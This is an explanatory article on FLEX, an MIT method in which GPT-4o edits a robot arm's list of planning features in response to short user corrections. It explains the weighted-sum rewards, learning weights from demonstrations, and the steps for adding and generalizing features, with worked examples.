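# FLEX, MIT's system for teaching robots from short spoken-style corrections

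## What FLEX is and the problem it addresses

FLEX, short for Flexible Feature Editing Pipeline, is a method for correcting a robot with short sentences in ordinary language. Its makers usually explain it with a simulated scene at a cluttered table. A robot arm carries a full cup of coffee, and the person watching types "Don't spill on the laptop!" The arm takes a new path that avoids both the laptop and a nearby phone, which the person never mentioned. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, the announcement on MIT's news site, Chu (2026) quotes Nathan Dennler, one of the four people behind FLEX: "there is some higher-level intention behind the words that you say."

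FLEX generalizes from laptops to phones using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model. Language models are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and answer written prompts. Dennler says people have written online about dropping a phone in water or spilling coffee on a computer, so language models "pick up on the idea that liquids plus devices leads to things not working."

The language model edits a list of quantities that the robot considers when it plans a path, and a mathematical planning procedure then looks for the best path under the new list. The procedure uses only the numbers on the list and never receives the person's sentence about the laptop, so what the person meant affects the arm only if it reaches the list. This mechanism is more modest than Chu's description of the robot as reasoning about why it should avoid the laptop.

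*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler, Sucholutsky and Bobu, 2026) contains examples that differ on whether a single sentence is enough to protect the phone. In the opening figure, as in the MIT announcement, one correction about a laptop leads to a rule for all electronics. In a longer example in the appendix, the robot learns to avoid the laptop and extends this to electronics only after the user adds, "Don't spill on my phone too."

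### The people and the paper

Andreea Bobu, an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, led the study. Her co-authors are Audrey Lee, who earned a master's degree at MIT in 2026; Dennler, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; and Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University. They did the work in MIT's Collaborative Learning and Autonomy Research (CLEAR) Lab, which Bobu heads. OKDIARIO's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café* describes the lab as devoted to household and assistive robots. The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium and a program on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing at the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing each provided part of the funding.

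The paper appeared in October 2026. MIT announced it on November 9 and said the team would present it that month at the Conference on Robot Learning, an annual research meeting.

In Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender la* (2026), Bobu argues for FLEX because homes vary, people care about different things, and no robot leaves the factory knowing what matters to its owner. She says FLEX can learn this from a sentence or two, without the owner having to spell out every rule. Infobae reports that the whole process takes about five seconds.

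### How a robot ranks its paths

A robot arm can move a cup across a table along infinitely many paths, so it needs a way to rank them. A trajectory is the full path of one movement, represented as a series of positions over time. In the paper's experiments with a simulated arm, each trajectory has 21 time steps, and each step includes the joint angles and the position and orientation of the arm's parts.

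A feature is a number computed from a trajectory and the scene, such as how close the robot's hand comes to a laptop or how far a cup tilts on the way. The features that a robot takes into account for a task make up its feature set, which Lee and colleagues also call its representation of the task. Each feature has a weight, a number that determines how much the feature counts for or against a trajectory. A trajectory's reward is a score, calculated by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The robot looks for the trajectory with the highest reward.

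Suppose the feature set has two entries, the cup's distance from its destination and its closeness to the laptop, both weighted to count against a path. A straight line over the laptop does well on the first and badly on the second. A detour takes the cup a little out of its way, but it scores better overall if the laptop weight is large enough. If there is a phone under the detour, the score stays the same because neither feature depends on the phone, so the arm will carry a full cup over it.

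The robot does not start out knowing the right features or the right weights. Researchers have often tried to supply both with demonstrations, example trajectories that show how someone wants the task done. Demonstrations are a good source for weights because they show how a person trades one consideration against another, but they are a poor source for features. Bild (2026) explains in *Teaching Robots What Really Matters* that from a path that keeps coffee away from a laptop, a robot might learn to avoid the laptop but miss that the person wants liquids kept away from electronics in general. The same path might also fit a wish to stay near a bowl on the other side of the table. More demonstrations with the objects rearranged would rule out some of these readings, but Lee and colleagues consider providing them too heavy a burden for an ordinary user.

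In FLEX, a correction is a sentence describing what the robot did wrong. For example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the object that matters and hints that a spill could damage it, a reason that no recorded path contains. FLEX therefore uses corrections to determine which features to include and demonstrations to determine their weights.

Bobu's sentence or two of correction may be all FLEX needs to find the right features, but the method still relies on demonstrations to learn how much each one counts. The timing differs slightly from popular accounts, in which the person types while the arm is moving. In the paper's model, the person watches what the robot does, notices how it differs from what they wanted, and then writes the correction. Volunteers in the user study could replay the movement as often as they liked before typing.

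### Three faults in a feature set

Much of the argument for FLEX rests on the claim that feature sets can go wrong in three ways. A set can be incomplete, include features irrelevant to the task, or describe the right thing at the wrong level. Lee and colleagues argue that no earlier method deals with all three.

Incompleteness is the easiest problem to picture. If a robot's only feature is the distance to the place where the cup should end up, it will take the direct route, even if that means carrying coffee over a laptop. Adjusting the feature's weight cannot fix this, because the weight only changes how much reaching the destination matters and gives the robot no reason to go around the laptop.

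Irrelevant features cause problems later, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. At first the table holds only a bowl. The user, who wrongly believes that the bowl matters, types "Go near the bowl," and the robot adds a feature for closeness to it. Then a laptop appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. In the next scene the bowl and the laptop overlap, so one feature draws the cup toward the spot that the other pushes it away from, which distorts the path. The user has to write "Wait, ignore the bowl now." The robot followed instructions throughout, and the bad feature that the user introduced became a visible problem only when the objects moved. A method that can add features but never remove them will keep carrying such irrelevant features from one scene to the next.

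The same example also shows how the robot can learn a feature at the wrong level of generality. The robot now avoids the laptop, but the user wants it to avoid anything a spill would ruin, such as a laptop, phone or calculator. Someone then puts a phone where it overlaps the laptop. A path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so the satisfied user types "Good, don't spill on my laptop." But none of the robot's features refers to the phone. If someone takes the laptop away, the arm has no reason to keep the coffee clear of the phone.

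This last scene is the strongest reason for editing features directly. The user judged the robot by its movement, which was correct even though the feature set behind it was wrong. Watching the arm longer would not have revealed the mistake unless the objects were moved. This matters for a household robot because people often move things around on their tables, and each new arrangement can expose a mistake that the old one hid.

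A feature can also be too general. A user may want coffee kept away from one old laptop with a damaged keyboard but not mind it near the other devices in the room. FLEX has a step for widening a feature but not for narrowing one, so it would have to add a specific feature and remove the broad one. That seems possible in principle, though the scenarios in the paper all go from specific to general.

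### One step for each fault

FLEX answers the three faults with three operations, which it applies in a fixed order after each correction:

- **ADD** puts a feature on the list when the correction concerns something that the existing features do not capture.
- **GENERALIZE** replaces a feature about one object with a feature about a kind of object, such as electronics in place of this laptop.
- **MASK** removes features that have no bearing on what the user wants.

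One sentence can trigger all of these edits. In the paper's opening example, FLEX responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the laptop to the list, broadening that entry to electronics, and removing a bowl that the robot had been tracking unnecessarily. Another sentence may require only one edit, or none if the list already covers what the user said.

In the paper, a language model decides the last operation by reading a written description of the scene and judging whether each feature is relevant. It can therefore remove an object from the list while the object is still in view, as it does with the bowl. Infobae and OKDIARIO instead credit this operation to the robot's computer vision, which they say checks which objects are still in view.

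Infobae also calls the widening step the central innovation. The FLEX researchers instead say the novelty lies in combining three kinds of edit. Each kind already had its own method, and members of the FLEX team had worked on all of them. Sucholutsky and Bobu co-wrote the 2024 paper on ALGAE, which adds features. Sucholutsky also worked on a 2024 method that uses language to remove irrelevant ones. Dennler and Bobu, with F. Amin, published GIFT in 2026, which widens features according to the intent behind them. FLEX contributes a single procedure that can make all three edits in response to the same correction, and experiments meant to show that a robot needs all three.

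### A research method tested mainly in simulation

FLEX is a research method, and nobody can yet buy a household robot that uses it. Lee and colleagues tested it mostly on a small grid and on a simulated Franka, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm's three tasks were to carry coffee past electronics, a lit candle past things that burn, and a bowling ball past things that break. Twelve volunteers also watched a simulated arm and typed corrections in their own words. The researchers used a simulation for the volunteers because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically, and they did not want a real arm doing that near people.

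The team did use a physical Franka arm to record expert demonstrations, which they later combined with the volunteers' corrections to check that FLEX could learn from real sentences and real movements. The full exchange, in which a person corrects a physical arm and sees it change its behavior, remains future work. The team also limits its claims to slow handling of rigid objects and to preferences that most people share. Almost everyone wants coffee kept away from electronics, so this is an easy example for a system that gets its common sense from a language model.

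## How the robot scores a path and learns the weights

The equation at the center of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* writes the reward as a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, Φ(τ) is the list of its feature values, and θ (theta) is the list of weights. The dot stands for the weighted sum of the feature values. Each feature value is a total over the time steps of the movement, so a path that keeps the cup beside the laptop for ten steps is penalized more than one that moves it past in two.

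Suppose an arm has only two ways to carry a cup across a table. Path A cuts over the corner of a laptop, and path B goes around it. The feature set has two entries, path length and laptop intrusion. Intrusion measures how far the hand comes inside a safety margin around the laptop, totaled over the movement. (The sample code that Lee and colleagues give the language model for their simulated arm measures closeness this way.) Length has a weight of −1 and intrusion a weight of −2.

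| Path | Length | Laptop intrusion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.45 | (−1 × 1.0) + (−2 × 0.45) = −1.9 |
| B | 1.3 | 0 | (−1 × 1.3) + (−2 × 0) = −1.3 |

The planner picks B because −1.3 is higher than −1.9. It would pick A if the intrusion weight were closer to zero than about −0.67, because the detour's extra length would then lower the reward more than the reduced intrusion would raise it. Only the ratio between the weights affects this choice. Doubling both weights doubles both rewards and leaves B ahead.

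In a weighted sum, each feature counts for the same amount whatever the values of the others. If someone minds the laptop only when the cup is full, separate weights for the laptop and the cup can't express that preference, so the robot needs a feature that combines the two. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of sum in ALGAE, which they introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, and list it among the limits of their method.

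### Working backwards from demonstrations

The example started with known weights, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to find them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain someone's behavior. It reverses the usual form of reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied it to learning from demonstrations in 2004, with a reward made of weighted features. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues added the probabilistic model of the demonstrator that FLEX uses.

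A model of the demonstrator is necessary because people demonstrate imperfectly. A hand slips, or someone guiding a heavy arm takes a slightly clumsy route. If the robot treated every demonstration as the best possible path, it would have to find a reason for each wobble. Lee and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator is "noisily rational," meaning that the person aims for the best path and usually comes close, but sometimes gives a worse one. In symbols:

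p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

The probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory is proportional to the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its reward. This gives about 0.15 for path A and 0.27 for path B. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of roughly 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, so a person with these weights would demonstrate B, the better path, about two times in three.

The probability depends on the gap between the two rewards, which is 0.6 here. If there were no gap, the two paths would be equally likely, and if the gap were 3, the person would demonstrate the better path about 95% of the time. The size of the weights therefore matters here, although it made no difference to the planner. Doubling both weights doubles the gap, which raises the probability of B from 0.65 to 0.77. Larger weights describe a demonstrator who strays from the best path less often.

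The robot sees the demonstrations and wants the weights, so it needs to run the model in reverse. Bayes' rule does this:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

D is the set of demonstrations. The rule multiplies how plausible some weights were beforehand, p(θ), by how probable the demonstrations would be if those weights were right. FLEX's model starts with a uniform prior, so all weights are equally plausible before the first demonstration.

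Suppose the robot is choosing between two descriptions of its user. Both give length a weight of −1, but the first gives laptop intrusion a weight of −2, while the second gives it 0 because the user does not mind it. Path B has a probability of 0.65 under the first description and 0.43 under the second. If the two descriptions start out equally plausible, one demonstration of B raises the first description's probability to about 60%, three raise it to 78%, and ten raise it to 98%. The evidence accumulates this way because the model treats demonstrations as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

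A real arm has infinitely many possible paths, so the total over all paths becomes an integral that nobody can solve exactly. Peng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of paths. The possible weights also form a continuous range, so they adjust the weights step by step toward values that make the demonstrations more probable. Lee and colleagues say that FLEX does not depend on any particular algorithm for this part.

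Demonstrations are good at showing how much a feature matters. A third path, C, has a length of 1.15 and an intrusion of 0.1, so it clips only the edge of the margin. Someone who demonstrates C has accepted a little extra length to get most of the clearance, but not the further length needed to get the rest. If the length weight is −1, C is the best of the three paths only when the intrusion weight is between about −0.43 and −1.5. Allowing for noise, one demonstration has narrowed the weight to a fairly small range. A robot couldn't narrow it this way from the words "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" alone.

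### What a demonstration leaves open

The example so far assumed that laptop intrusion was already on the list. Without it, the robot has only the length of the path to work with when the user demonstrates B again.

The person took a path of length 1.3 when a path of length 1.0 was available. With length as its only feature, the robot can explain this choice only by inferring that the person likes long paths. A length weight of +2 gives the longer path, B, a probability of 0.65, the same as the true weights did, and larger positive weights fit the demonstration even better. A robot that learned such a weight would take needlessly long routes across an empty table, and it might well carry the cup over the laptop.

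More demonstrations do not fix this. Suppose someone takes the laptop away, and the user now chooses a direct path of length 1.0 over a detour of 1.3. The earlier demonstration required a positive weight on length, but the new one requires a negative weight. The best compromise is zero, so the robot ignores length and learns nothing useful from either demonstration. If intrusion is back on the list of features, the original weights of −1 and −2 make both choices more likely than not.

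To get around the problem, a robot could skip the features and fit a reward directly to raw data about itself and the scene. Peng and colleagues tried this using demonstrations for a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop. The raw data came to 97 numbers for each of 21 time steps. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, this approach scored 0.40 when the goal had moved and 0.38 when the laptop had moved. Picking a path at random scored 0.37 and 0.38. The demonstrations were useful only once the robot had a suitable feature to weight. ALGAE, which also used demonstrations but found such a feature first, scored 0.90 and 0.93.

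Because demonstrations leave this quantity open, FLEX looks for it in the user's sentences. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), an earlier study from Bobu's group, offers some separate evidence that sentences are useful for this. It compared two ways of learning from demonstrations that came with written instructions. In the older method, the instruction is one more input to the neural network that computes the reward. In the new method, a language model first reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to it. Training then penalizes the network whenever changing one of the other numbers changes the reward. In simulation, the older method needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do about as well. Both methods had the instructions, so the improvement came from using them to identify which numbers matter.

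The same study also shows that a demonstration can help identify a feature, at least when a sentence narrows the options, so the division of labor is less clear-cut than in the argument for FLEX. People often say things like "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model the vague instruction, the accompanying demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked what the person meant. The model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

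FLEX's editing prompts include a description of the scene, the task, the corrections so far and the current feature list, but no record of how the arm or the person moved. If the user types "Stay away" at a table with a laptop, a bowl and a phone, the language model has to guess which object the user means from common sense and whatever the user typed earlier.

### Editing the features and refitting the weights in turn

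The robot needs to find the feature set and weights that together best explain what the person wants. Searching for both at once is hard because almost any quantity that a program can compute from a path and a scene could be a feature. FLEX therefore alternates between them. It first edits the feature set while keeping the weights fixed, then keeps the new feature set fixed while it relearns the weights from the demonstrations.

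In the two-path example, the robot starts with length as its only feature and one demonstration of path B, from which it has learned a length weight of +2, so it favors long paths. It plans a roundabout route that happens to cross the laptop. The user types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model adds laptop intrusion to the feature list and writes the code to compute it. The robot then has to refit both weights, because the +2 was a side effect of the missing feature and keeping it would make the robot continue to favor long paths.

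The user's sentence makes the correct weights possible to express, but the robot needs a second demonstration to favor them. With path B as the only demonstration, a length weight of +2 and an intrusion weight of 0 explain the user's choice exactly as well as the correct weights of −1 and −2. The demonstration at the table without a laptop favors the correct weights, because the direct path the user chose there has a probability of 0.57 under them and 0.35 under the wrong ones.

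ALGAE already alternated between adding features and fitting weights, but without a person's sentence to guide it. It shows a language model the demonstration and the robot's current best path, and asks for one feature that would explain the difference. Then it refits the weights, plans again, and repeats until the two paths are close enough. In simulation, Peng and colleagues judged this by comparing the paths using the true features, which a robot in a real home would not have. In FLEX, the user instead notices when the movement is wrong and says what is wrong with it.

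Lee and colleagues model the user as having their own features and weights, just as the robot does. What the user types could depend on both feature sets and both sets of weights, but the model assumes that it depends only on the feature sets. Under this assumption, a correction carries information about which features matter but not how much they matter, so FLEX's editing step doesn't need the weights.

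Under this assumption, Bayes' rule applies to features as well. A candidate feature set is more probable if a person who cared about those features would be more likely to type this correction to a robot with the current list. The prior is again uniform, which assumes that the robot's current list has no bearing on the user's true list. That is a little odd for a method that edits the current list and keeps everything the correction gives no reason to change.

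FLEX never calculates these probabilities. It asks GPT-4o for the edits and uses the answer. Bayes' rule gives a calculation for the weights that a computer can carry out, at least approximately. For the features, it explains why asking a language model is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that the model's answer is the most probable one.

The assumption suits "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" but not "Stay even further away from the laptop", where FLEX ignores the part about strength. A robot may pass over the laptop because it has no laptop feature or because that feature's weight is too small, and a user watching the arm would probably type the same correction in both cases. In the second case, the feature list may need no edit, and refitting the weights to the same demonstrations would give the same weights as before.

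### Words alone do not set the weights

The Infobae article, including Bobu's remark about one or two sentences, does not mention the demonstrations. In the grid tests, Lee and colleagues learned the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. For the test with real movements, they used the experts' recordings from the physical Franka arm. The volunteers in the user study gave no demonstrations.

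Lee and colleagues do not state how many demonstrations FLEX used for each task. In related studies, Peng and colleagues recorded three per task when they tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, by having a person steer it remotely. Hwang and colleagues collected 1,200 on a real Franka arm, or 24 for each of 50 preferences, by having two experts move the arm by hand. These figures are hard to compare directly because ALGAE had to fit weights for a short list of features, while Hwang and colleagues trained a neural network to handle many preferences at once. FLEX still needs demonstrations, but it may not need many because it is closer to ALGAE in this respect.

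Peng and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-4o proposed both the features and the weights without seeing a demonstration. On the laptop task, it scored 0.63 when the goal had moved and 0.61 when the laptop had moved, well below ALGAE's 0.90 and 0.93. The two methods scored about the same when the preference was to keep the cup away from a person.

The laptop result is good evidence for having a short and correct feature list, but much weaker evidence that demonstrations are a better source of weights than a language model's guess. Peng and colleagues also tested a method that took its features, but not its weights, from the language model, and it did worse still on the same task, with scores of 0.53 and 0.54. Peng and colleagues blame the low scores on the long lists full of irrelevant features that both methods tended to produce.

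FLEX's experiments also do not settle whether the robot should learn weights from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues compare FLEX with three other ways of editing the feature set, and all four learn their weights from demonstrations, so the experiments can only show which way of editing works best. The case for using demonstrations rests on the argument that movements reveal trade-offs that short sentences usually leave out. That argument seems sound to the extent that users speak as the model assumes.

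Weights learned from demonstrations reflect the trade-offs of whoever gave them. In the test with real movements, this caused no conflict between the experts and the volunteers, because the researchers had fixed the preference in advance. Someone using FLEX at home would have to demonstrate some movements or accept an expert's judgment of how long a detour the robot should take to protect a laptop.

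## Adding a feature the robot lacks

Demonstrations can only set weights for features already on the robot's list, so FLEX begins each round of editing by checking whether a feature is missing. This ADD step uses up to two prompts to GPT-4o. With the first, the model decides whether the user's correction calls for a new feature and, if so, names it. With the second, it writes a short program that computes the feature.

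### From a correction to a name

The naming prompt starts with the scene description, which gives each object's position and a few of its properties. The laptop in the coffee task, for example, has the properties "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic".

The appendix to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes a set of sample inputs. The task is "Move the full coffee cup", and the user has already asked the arm to swerve near a bowl, to stop swinging the coffee so much, and to keep away from the laptop. The feature list contains `distance_to_bowl`, `coffee_orientation` and `laptop_avoidance`. The user then types, "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop". ADD should leave this list unchanged, because the laptop is already on it and MASK handles removing the bowl.

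GPT-4o has a fixed reply for such cases, "NO NEW FEATURE". Lee and colleagues write the decision as a sufficiency score b, which is 1 if the current features already capture the correction and 0 if they do not:

ADD(ℓ, Φ) = Φ if b = 1, or Φ ∪ {φ′} if b = 0

Here ℓ is the correction, Φ is the current feature set, and φ′ is the single new feature added to Φ. GPT-4o outputs its verdict and its proposal in the same reply.

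The prompt favors a short list of features. Lee and colleagues tell GPT-4o to propose a feature about an object on the table only if the task or the correction implies that the object matters. They also warn it that the program computing the reward will not have access to the user's words. Without that warning, a language model might propose a vague feature that depends on the user's sentence for its details.

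If a feature is missing, GPT-4o names one to add and justifies it in a sentence that refers to the correction. A program must be able to compute the feature from the arm's position relative to one type of visible object. In an example from Infobae, a user tells an arm carrying a bowling ball not to drop it on a mug, and the obvious feature to add is the distance to the mug.

GPT-4o decides this from the features' names. The sample inputs do not include the features' code, so GPT-4o would probably count a feature called `laptop_avoidance` as covering the laptop even if its code did something else.

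The prompt also presents the correction as the user's answer after the robot "asked for more clarification", although FLEX never asks anything. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group of researchers, describes a method that tells a language model that a person's behavior has changed, has it propose hidden preferences that might explain the change, and lets it question the person when it is unsure. In FLEX's ADD step, GPT-4o can't ask and has to choose between one feature and none.

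### From a name to a number

Next, GPT-4o writes the feature as a Python function that takes the scene description and a batch of possible trajectories and returns one number for each trajectory. Lee and colleagues put two sample functions in the prompt for GPT-4o to imitate, one for distance and one for orientation.

The distance function for the simulated arm starts by looking up the position of every object with a given name, type or property. At each of the 21 time steps, it measures the horizontal distance d between the robot's hand and the object. Only distances below a margin of 0.4 (presumably meters) count, and each counts by how far the hand is inside the margin:

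feature value = sum over time steps of max(0, 0.4 − d)

If the hand passes a laptop at distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and stays farther away for the rest of the movement, those three points contribute 0.3, 0.15 and 0. Their total, 0.45, is the laptop intrusion of path A in the earlier example.

The function measures only horizontal distance, so a cup just above the laptop gets the same value as a cup high above it. This works for coffee, which falls when it spills, but less well for a lit candle, which is safer the higher it passes over a box of tissues.

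The function looks up the laptop's position each time it runs, so it still works after someone moves the laptop. If there is no laptop, it returns 0 for every path and has no effect on the arm's choice. If there are two, it averages their totals, so a path with an intrusion of 0.45 at one laptop and none at the other gets 0.225. With the weight unchanged, putting a second laptop on the table halves the penalty for passing over the first.

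The sample function `distance_to_book` is misleadingly named, because its value rises as the hand gets closer to the book. The sample for the grid tests adds up the actual distances, capped at 3 per step, so its value falls as the robot approaches. Either version works, because the robot learns the weight afterwards. If a user wants the robot to avoid books, the weight will be negative for the arm's version and positive for the grid's.

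So "Go near the bowl" and "Stay away from the bowl" could lead to the same function. FLEX then uses the demonstrations to learn whether the user wants the cup near the bowl or away from it, even though the sentence already made that clear.

The orientation function measures how far the hand tilts the cup from upright. At each time step it adds 0 if the hand is vertical, about 0.13 if it tilts by 30 degrees, and 1 if it is horizontal. It involves no other object, so it can capture complaints about the movement itself. In the sample inputs, `coffee_orientation` presumably responds to "Don't swing the coffee so much", although a cup can swing from side to side without tilting.

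### What a reader of the code can check

Each of these functions is at most about a dozen lines long, and a programmer can find its quirks by reading it. One quirk is the averaging over laptops. Another is that the grid's distance function divides by the number of matching objects, which would be zero if the object disappeared. The arm's version guards against this. A neural network trained to compute the same quantity would have no line of code where someone could spot or fix such a mistake.

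This mostly helps engineers. According to Infobae, Dennler says nobody can expect consumers to learn the mathematics robots use to plan their paths. Ordinary users might still learn something from the feature names, since `distance_to_bowl` on a list shows fairly clearly that the robot is taking the bowl into account.

Code that runs can still measure the wrong thing. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behavior, compares how different systems test code written by language models. Eureka generates reward functions, trains a robot's control program with each one, and ranks the functions by how well the trained programs do on the actual task. Code-as-Monitor, which generates checks that run while a robot is working, tests only that the code runs.

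FLEX prompts GPT-4o to ensure that its code is executable and will work when objects move. Lee and colleagues do not describe a separate test of either requirement. The demonstrations offer some protection. If there are enough of them, a function that measures something irrelevant should get a small weight because it will not help explain them. But the arm would still pass over the laptop, and the user would have to notice and complain again.

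### How ADD can go wrong

When Lee and colleagues ran ADD by itself on the grid, it erred in 9 of 105 trials. They counted an error when ADD proposed an unneeded feature, failed to propose a needed one, or proposed the wrong one.

A needless feature does little harm if it duplicates an existing one. If the list has `laptop_avoidance` and GPT-4o adds `distance_to_laptop` with the same code, only the sum of the two weights affects the robot's choices. A feature for an irrelevant object is worse because it can gain a weight by coincidence. ADD can introduce such a feature even when it works as intended, for example when the user wrongly believes that the bowl matters.

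A wrong object name can be hard to notice. Suppose the user says "computer", the scene description says "laptop", and GPT-4o writes a function that looks up "computer". Lee and colleagues tell it to use only objects and properties that exist in the scene, but if it doesn't, the lookup should find nothing and a function modeled on the arm's sample will return 0 for every path, with no error message. The next time the user complains, the list already contains a feature called `distance_to_computer`, and GPT-4o may infer from the name that nothing is missing.

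ADD is designed to add only one object per sentence, so if someone types "Keep the coffee away from my laptop and my passport", it will leave one of them out. The prompt asks GPT-4o to consider every object the user mentions, then choose the single most likely one without mixing types. Widening the new feature might cover the other object too if the two are similar, like a laptop and a phone. A laptop and a passport have less in common, so if ADD chose the laptop, the user would probably have to mention the passport again.

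### ALGAE and the list that only grows

ADD builds on ALGAE, which Peng and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning. ALGAE adds features in much the same way, with one prompt to name the feature and another to write its code, but it looks for missing features in the person's movements.

FLEX starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. In each round of the loop described earlier, the prompt labels the robot's planned path as incorrect and the human demonstration as correct. GPT-4o reasons step by step about what the demonstration did better, then names one feature and gives a confidence level.

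This worked almost perfectly on small grids, where Peng and colleagues report scores of 0.99 or 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, for avoiding a stove, avoiding lava and reaching water. It worked less well on the simulated arm. Outside the laptop task, ALGAE scored between 0.53 and 0.73 on keeping the mug low over the table, holding it upright and staying away from a person, while random paths scored between 0.34 and 0.39. The prompt for the arm also helped GPT-4o by describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping.

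Peng and colleagues also removed two relevant features at once, such as laptop distance and cup orientation, and the score rose with each round as ALGAE recovered them. ALGAE has an advantage over ADD here because it can look for a second missing feature in the next round without human input, whereas FLEX needs another sentence.

The tasks on Spot, the four-legged robot, included watering a plant from the right height and carrying a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE did better than a method in which GPT-4o wrote the features and weights without seeing a demonstration, and its lead was larger than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and GPT-4o alone had written features for the robot's position relative to every object in it.

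There is also some evidence that adding features helps the people who use robots. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues had users step in when a robot made a mistake in a household task. The robot then learned a feature describing the failure and changed its behavior. In an experiment with 48 participants, this improved the robot's performance and the participants' ratings of workload, usability and trust. The experiment compared this approach with a version that added no feature, so it supports adding features in general more than any particular way of finding them.

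Lee and colleagues use ALGAE as the add-only method in their comparisons with FLEX, but it is not entirely clear what input their version received. They write that it uses both the user's correction and demonstrations, but also that its prompts exactly follow the original ones, which have no place for a correction. If ALGAE never received the corrections, the comparison tests the effect of having them as well as the difference between only adding features and editing them in several ways.

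Peng and colleagues designed ALGAE to keep the list short by adding one feature at a time and stopping when the robot's path matched the demonstration. But the prompts for the grid and the arm require GPT-4o to add a feature that is not yet on the list, even if the robot needs none. ALGAE also can't remove features, so a robot could collect many over months of use. OKDIARIO reports Dennler's concern that such a list can become very long and fill with things no longer in the room.

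Features for absent objects are mostly a nuisance if the code follows the arm's sample function, because they return 0. Features for irrelevant objects that are still in the room can make the robot learn the wrong preferences. Suppose the list contains path length, laptop intrusion and an unnecessary feature for closeness to a bowl. The bowl stands beside the detour, so path B scores 0.3 for bowl closeness and path A scores 0. The user's true weights are −1, −2 and 0, which put B ahead of A by 0.6. Weights of −1, 0 and +3 also put B ahead by 0.6, but they would belong to a user who likes the bowl and does not mind the laptop. A demonstration of path B fits both sets of weights equally well.

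Now someone moves the bowl next to the laptop, so path A scores 0.45 for bowl closeness and path B scores 0. If the robot has learned the wrong weights, it gives A a reward of 0.35 and B −1.3, so it carries the coffee over the corner of the laptop. A robot without the bowl feature could not have made this mistake. Demonstrations with the bowl in other places would correct it, but each irrelevant feature adds coincidences for the demonstrations to rule out.

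## Widening a feature from one object to a kind

After ADD has run, the robot may have a feature for laptops and nothing that covers a phone. GENERALIZE, the next step, can widen the laptop feature to cover electronics in general. Lee and colleagues define it as an edit that keeps the number of features the same:

GENERALIZE(ℓ, Φ) = Φ′, where |Φ′| = |Φ|

As before, ℓ is the correction and Φ is the feature set. The vertical bars mean the number of features in a set. A set of three features still has three afterwards, but one of them may cover more objects.

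### From a complaint to a reason

GENERALIZE uses three kinds of prompt. The first is for stating the reason behind the correction, which Lee and colleagues call the intent and write as ω (omega). Given the scene description, the task, and the earlier and new corrections, GPT-4o explains in at most two sentences what the robot needs to achieve and why the person probably said this. It should leave out where things are, because they may move. For "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a good answer would be that the person wants to keep liquid away from devices it could damage.

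With the second prompt, GPT-4o checks whether the intent is relevant to each feature in the list. If it is, GPT-4o can rename the feature after a property of the objects in the scene. Otherwise it outputs "NO CHANGE". In a list with `distance_to_bowl`, `coffee_orientation` and `laptop_avoidance`, only `laptop_avoidance` should change, to something like `electronic_avoidance`. The bowl feature should stay the same because the bowl has nothing to do with protecting devices. The cup's tilt matters a great deal for spills, but `coffee_orientation` should also stay the same because it isn't about an object on the table, so there is no kind of object to widen it to.

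GPT-4o then writes new code for the renamed feature, using the same prompt as in ADD, and the new function replaces the old one. If it follows the sample function, the main change is that it looks up the positions of everything with the property "electronic" instead of "laptop". If someone later puts a calculator on the table, the function will include it without another prompt, provided that the calculator's description contains the word "electronic".

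Two features can end up with the same name. If the laptop feature is still narrow when the user types "Don't spill on my phone too", ADD runs first and will probably add a feature for the phone. GENERALIZE should then rename both, because Lee and colleagues tell GPT-4o to give features the same name if they matter for the same reason. Like the duplicates ADD can create, the shared name does little harm.

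### Choosing among listed properties

GPT-4o can't invent the property it uses. Lee and colleagues tell it to choose a single property, and only from those in the scene description. Their example description for the coffee task contains these:

| Object | Properties |
|---|---|
| Laptop | laptop, rectangular, metal, electronic |
| Phone | phone, lightweight, metal, electronic |
| Bowl | bowl, wooden, lightweight, round, dishware |

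The laptop and the phone share two properties, "metal" and "electronic", and the choice between them depends on the intent. Coffee ruins a phone by getting into its circuits, so an intent about damage to devices points to "electronic".

On this table, the robot would plan the same paths with either property, because both apply to the laptop and the phone but not to the bowl. A wrong choice would become visible only later, when the arm detoured around a metal spoon or didn't avoid a device with a plastic case.

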